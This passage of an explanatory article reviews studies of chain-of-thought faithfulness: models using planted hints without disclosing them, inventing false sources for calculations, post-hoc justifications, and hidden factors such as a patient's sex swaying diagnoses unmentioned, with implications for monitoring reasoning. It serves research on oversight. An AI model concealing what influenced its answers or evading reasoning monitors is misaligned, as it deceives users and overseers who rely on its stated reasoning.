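A low rate for complex hints can also mean that models ignored them. Dhoot and Hao point out that a model might be unable to work out the hint or might not try, and that their experiment can't distinguish either case from a tendency to be open.

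METR avoided this problem by making sure that models used the hint. Its researchers wrote maths questions with whole-number answers, so that guessing was impractical, and kept those that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts. They then added one of 131 hints of varying difficulty and an instruction that made models use hints much more often than usual. If the model then gave the right answer, it had almost certainly used the hint.

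The researchers classed a hint as requiring written reasoning if the model, without writing any, could read it correctly at most 1% of the time. In 21,272 responses that used such hints, they found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it worked out the hint nor mentioned having one. METR acknowledges that the unusual instruction may have encouraged models to be open about the hints. But the two studies agree about complex hints despite having different weaknesses, so together they are more convincing than either alone.

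Another 2025 study, *Unspoken Hints*, found a similar difference on two sets of maths problems. Models often used simple hints without mentioning them, but acknowledged more than 80% of correct hints written as equations.

### Showing the working without naming the source

METR's result depends on what counts as disclosure. In an example from the post, the hint reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16, later writes that it wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. It shows every step from the hint to the answer but gives a false account of where the numbers came from.

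METR counted this as faithful under its relaxed definition, which accepts either the main steps or an acknowledgement of the hint. Under a strict definition, which requires the acknowledgement, models were not reliably faithful even with complex hints. A model that needs to write out a calculation therefore shows it in the text, but may not show why it made that calculation.

The same distinction affects the replication by Dhoot and Hao. For simple hints, their judge checked whether the reasoning attributed the answer to the hint. For complex hints, it checked whether the model had written out the decoding, for example by turning letters into numbers. A model could pass the second check without acknowledging the hint, so some of the difference between 38 points and 5 may come from using different checks.

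How much that matters depends on what an observer wants to know. METR gave a second language model the maths question and the response, but not the hint, and asked it whether the first model had solved the problem. The second model detected hint use 99.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. It did nearly as well when the hints were trivial. Detection was probably easier than usual because the problems were so hard that a response without a real solution would stand out. A plausible argument for the wrong answer to a law exam question would be harder to detect.

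Dhoot and Hao also measured necessity for each model and hint, defined as the model's accuracy at decoding the hint with reasoning minus its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. They used five kinds of hint at three levels of difficulty. With reasoning, nearly every model decoded nearly every hint. Without reasoning, most models could still solve short logic puzzles, but two open models, gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B, could decode almost nothing. Most models needed written steps for a hint that involved multiplying large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did not.

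Those two models may not have multiplied the full numbers. One hint asks for (381 × 350) mod 4, and the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Dividing 81 by 4 leaves 1 and dividing 50 by 4 leaves 2, so the answer is 1 × 2 = 2, or C. This shortcut could also explain why accuracy without reasoning hardly changed as the numbers got longer. Either way, the models could use the hint without writing anything down.

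Models mostly disclosed their use of hints, even hints they could decode directly, so necessity probably wasn't the main reason for disclosure. Undisclosed use never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint, and it had little or no correlation with necessity. Dhoot and Hao suggest that training may have given models a habit of explaining themselves, and warn that further training could remove a habit that the task doesn't require.

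A model that needs its chain-of-thought to answer a question therefore seems likely to show its working there, but being able to answer without it is a poor reason to expect the model to conceal its reasoning. The models also differ in ways that the easiness of the questions doesn't explain. GPT-5.5 was the least likely to disclose a simple hint it had followed, but only moderately likely to follow one. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often and was about average in disclosing them.

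### Influences that nobody planted

Hints are artificial, so they might show only how models respond to strange prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for undisclosed influences on models' answers to ordinary prompts. It uses 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no.

In one such pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was further south, it correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and almost always answered no. When the places were swapped, it wrongly answered no in 63% of attempts. In one of these, it argued that comparing places on different continents wasn't meaningful. In other pairs, models changed the facts between the two questions to support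 the same answer, for example by giving the same film two release dates.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across the group of similar questions, and its errors matched that leaning. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

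The more capable models mostly did better here, the reverse of the 2023 trend. Accuracy may again explain part of this, because a model that answers both questions correctly can't be flagged. But it doesn't explain all of it, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had a rate of 1.84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 0.45%, although they were about equally accurate.

The ease hypothesis can account for some of these cases. Probes could partly predict the model's leaning from its activations before it began to reason, so the text may well have been post hoc, although the researchers can't rule out that the wording of a question instead affects which facts a model recalls. If the text was post hoc, the questions still weren't easy in the ordinary sense, since the model got one of each pair wrong. But saying no was easy, because a default answer, much like a planted hint, is available without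 any work, whether or not the model could work out the right one.

The same paper reports cases on hard maths problems in which a model made an obviously illogical jump, reached the correct answer and presented it as proved. When the researchers showed the model that step separately, it identified the step as illogical. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats such breaks in the argument as a second cause of unfaithful reasoning, alongside post-hoc reasoning. These breaks can occur even when the model didn't have the answer from the start, because it may guess after getting stuck partway through a difficult proof.

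### Strong and weak prior beliefs

In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) studied how a model's initial belief about the answer affects the reasoning it writes and how it then uses that reasoning. They measured belief by the probabilities the model gives each option when it answers directly. A belief is strong if one option gets 95%, for example, and weak if the options get equal probabilities. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly on commonsense questions.

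The models usually kept their original answer on questions where their belief was strong, as the ease hypothesis predicts. Their reasoning on these questions was also shorter and did less to rule out other options. But their reasoning was more often unfaithful on questions where their belief was weak.

Wan and colleagues had four stronger models read the reasoning and vote on which option it supported, and they called a response unfaithful if its final answer was a different option. This definition makes the result less surprising, because a model with a strong belief tends to argue for it and then give the matching answer, while a model with a weak belief may argue for one option and choose another.

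The same researchers also gave models another model's reasoning for an option that differed from their direct answer. The table shows how often the models chose that option.

| Task | Model answering | Strong belief (%) | Medium belief (%) | Weak belief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo 2 7B | 50 | 64 | 78 |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral 7B | 51 | 72 | 83 |
| Social IQa | OLMo 2 7B | 42 | 43 | 57 |
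| Social IQa | Mistral 7B | 38 | 57 | 70 |

Models were less likely to follow the text when their confidence in their own answer was high, but they still followed it in about 40% to 50% of those cases.

This evidence shows that a high same-answer rate and one common kind of unfaithfulness tend to occur on different questions, so researchers can't estimate that kind of unfaithfulness from the same-answer rate. It can't show that models leave planted hints unmentioned more often when their belief is weak, because none of it measures disclosure.

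### Omissions in reasoning that the model needs

The reply by Emmons and colleagues would be weaker if models also left out influences when they couldn't answer without reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for such cases in harmless but difficult prediction tasks. In one task, a model chooses among ten thyroid conditions based on 22 facts about a patient. In another, it chooses among 48 illnesses based on the patient's age, sex and interview answers. Most of their results come from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

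To test whether the reasoning was necessary, they made the model answer without reasoning first and measured the probability it gave the correct diagnosis. If this was below 1%, they treated the reasoning as necessary for that answer. To measure a fact's influence, they removed it from the prompt and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without it, usually over about 1,000 responses for each version.

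Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. At least 10 of those 50 points, or 20% of the correct responses, then owe something to the patient's sex. In general, if a is the accuracy with the fact and b the accuracy without it, the minimum share is

(a − b) ÷ a.

An open model should cite the fact as a reason in at least that share of its correct responses. Repeating the fact in a list of the patient's details didn't count, because the judge checked whether the model had actively used it.

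In the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses that required reasoning, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. It also clearly fell short of the standard for age and sex in the second task. It fell short for two other facts, one of them in a task about Olympic athletes, but by amounts that could be due to chance.

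Bürger and colleagues calculated these percentages only for patients where the fact raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 8 percentage points, so we can't conclude that sex affects 19% of all the model's diagnoses. Selecting cases this way makes sense for finding out whether such failures exist, but it gives little information about how common they are.

The measure of which diagnoses needed reasoning is also imperfect. Bürger and colleagues may have included some that the model could have made without reasoning if the format had been different. The same problem arises with the distilled models that did badly when they had to skip their reasoning.

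Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model needs its reasoning for the laboratory values but can account for sex without it, just before answering, which would still fit the ease hypothesis. They took responses written when the prompt left out the fact and found the point at which the model's answer stopped changing. They then added the fact to the prompt, kept the written text up to that point the same, and made the model answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must normally have come through what the model wrote, although a model that has just settled on an answer might not respond much to any new fact.

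Zaman and Srivastava similarly found that a hint can affect the answer partly through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests this happens because hidden information nudges the choices a model makes as it writes, while each step still looks plausible. For example, if a patient's sex makes the model slightly more likely to dwell on one test result than on another, it can change the diagnosis even though the reasoning never mentions sex.

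The answer wasn't settled when the reasoning began, so this isn't rationalisation. It supports the third position and is evidence against any claim that reasoning leaves out real influences only on easy questions.

The work by Bürger and colleagues doesn't overturn the results on complex hints. To use the hint about X and D, a model has to do arithmetic unrelated to the question. Taking account of a patient's sex requires no separate calculation, so the influence of sex can be spread in small amounts across reasoning about other things. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work once an influence needs enough consecutive steps of its own, provided that the model writes legibly and nobody has trained it to hide its reasoning. Their experiments didn't test influences that need that many steps, or any model with more than 31 billion parameters.

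The post on nudged reasoning concludes that nudges might lead to some harmful behaviour but couldn't support a complex scheme, because a model would have to work one out in writing. That seems right, but a model can do a good deal of harm without a complex scheme if it slightly favours one group of patients or job applicants in thousands of separate decisions.
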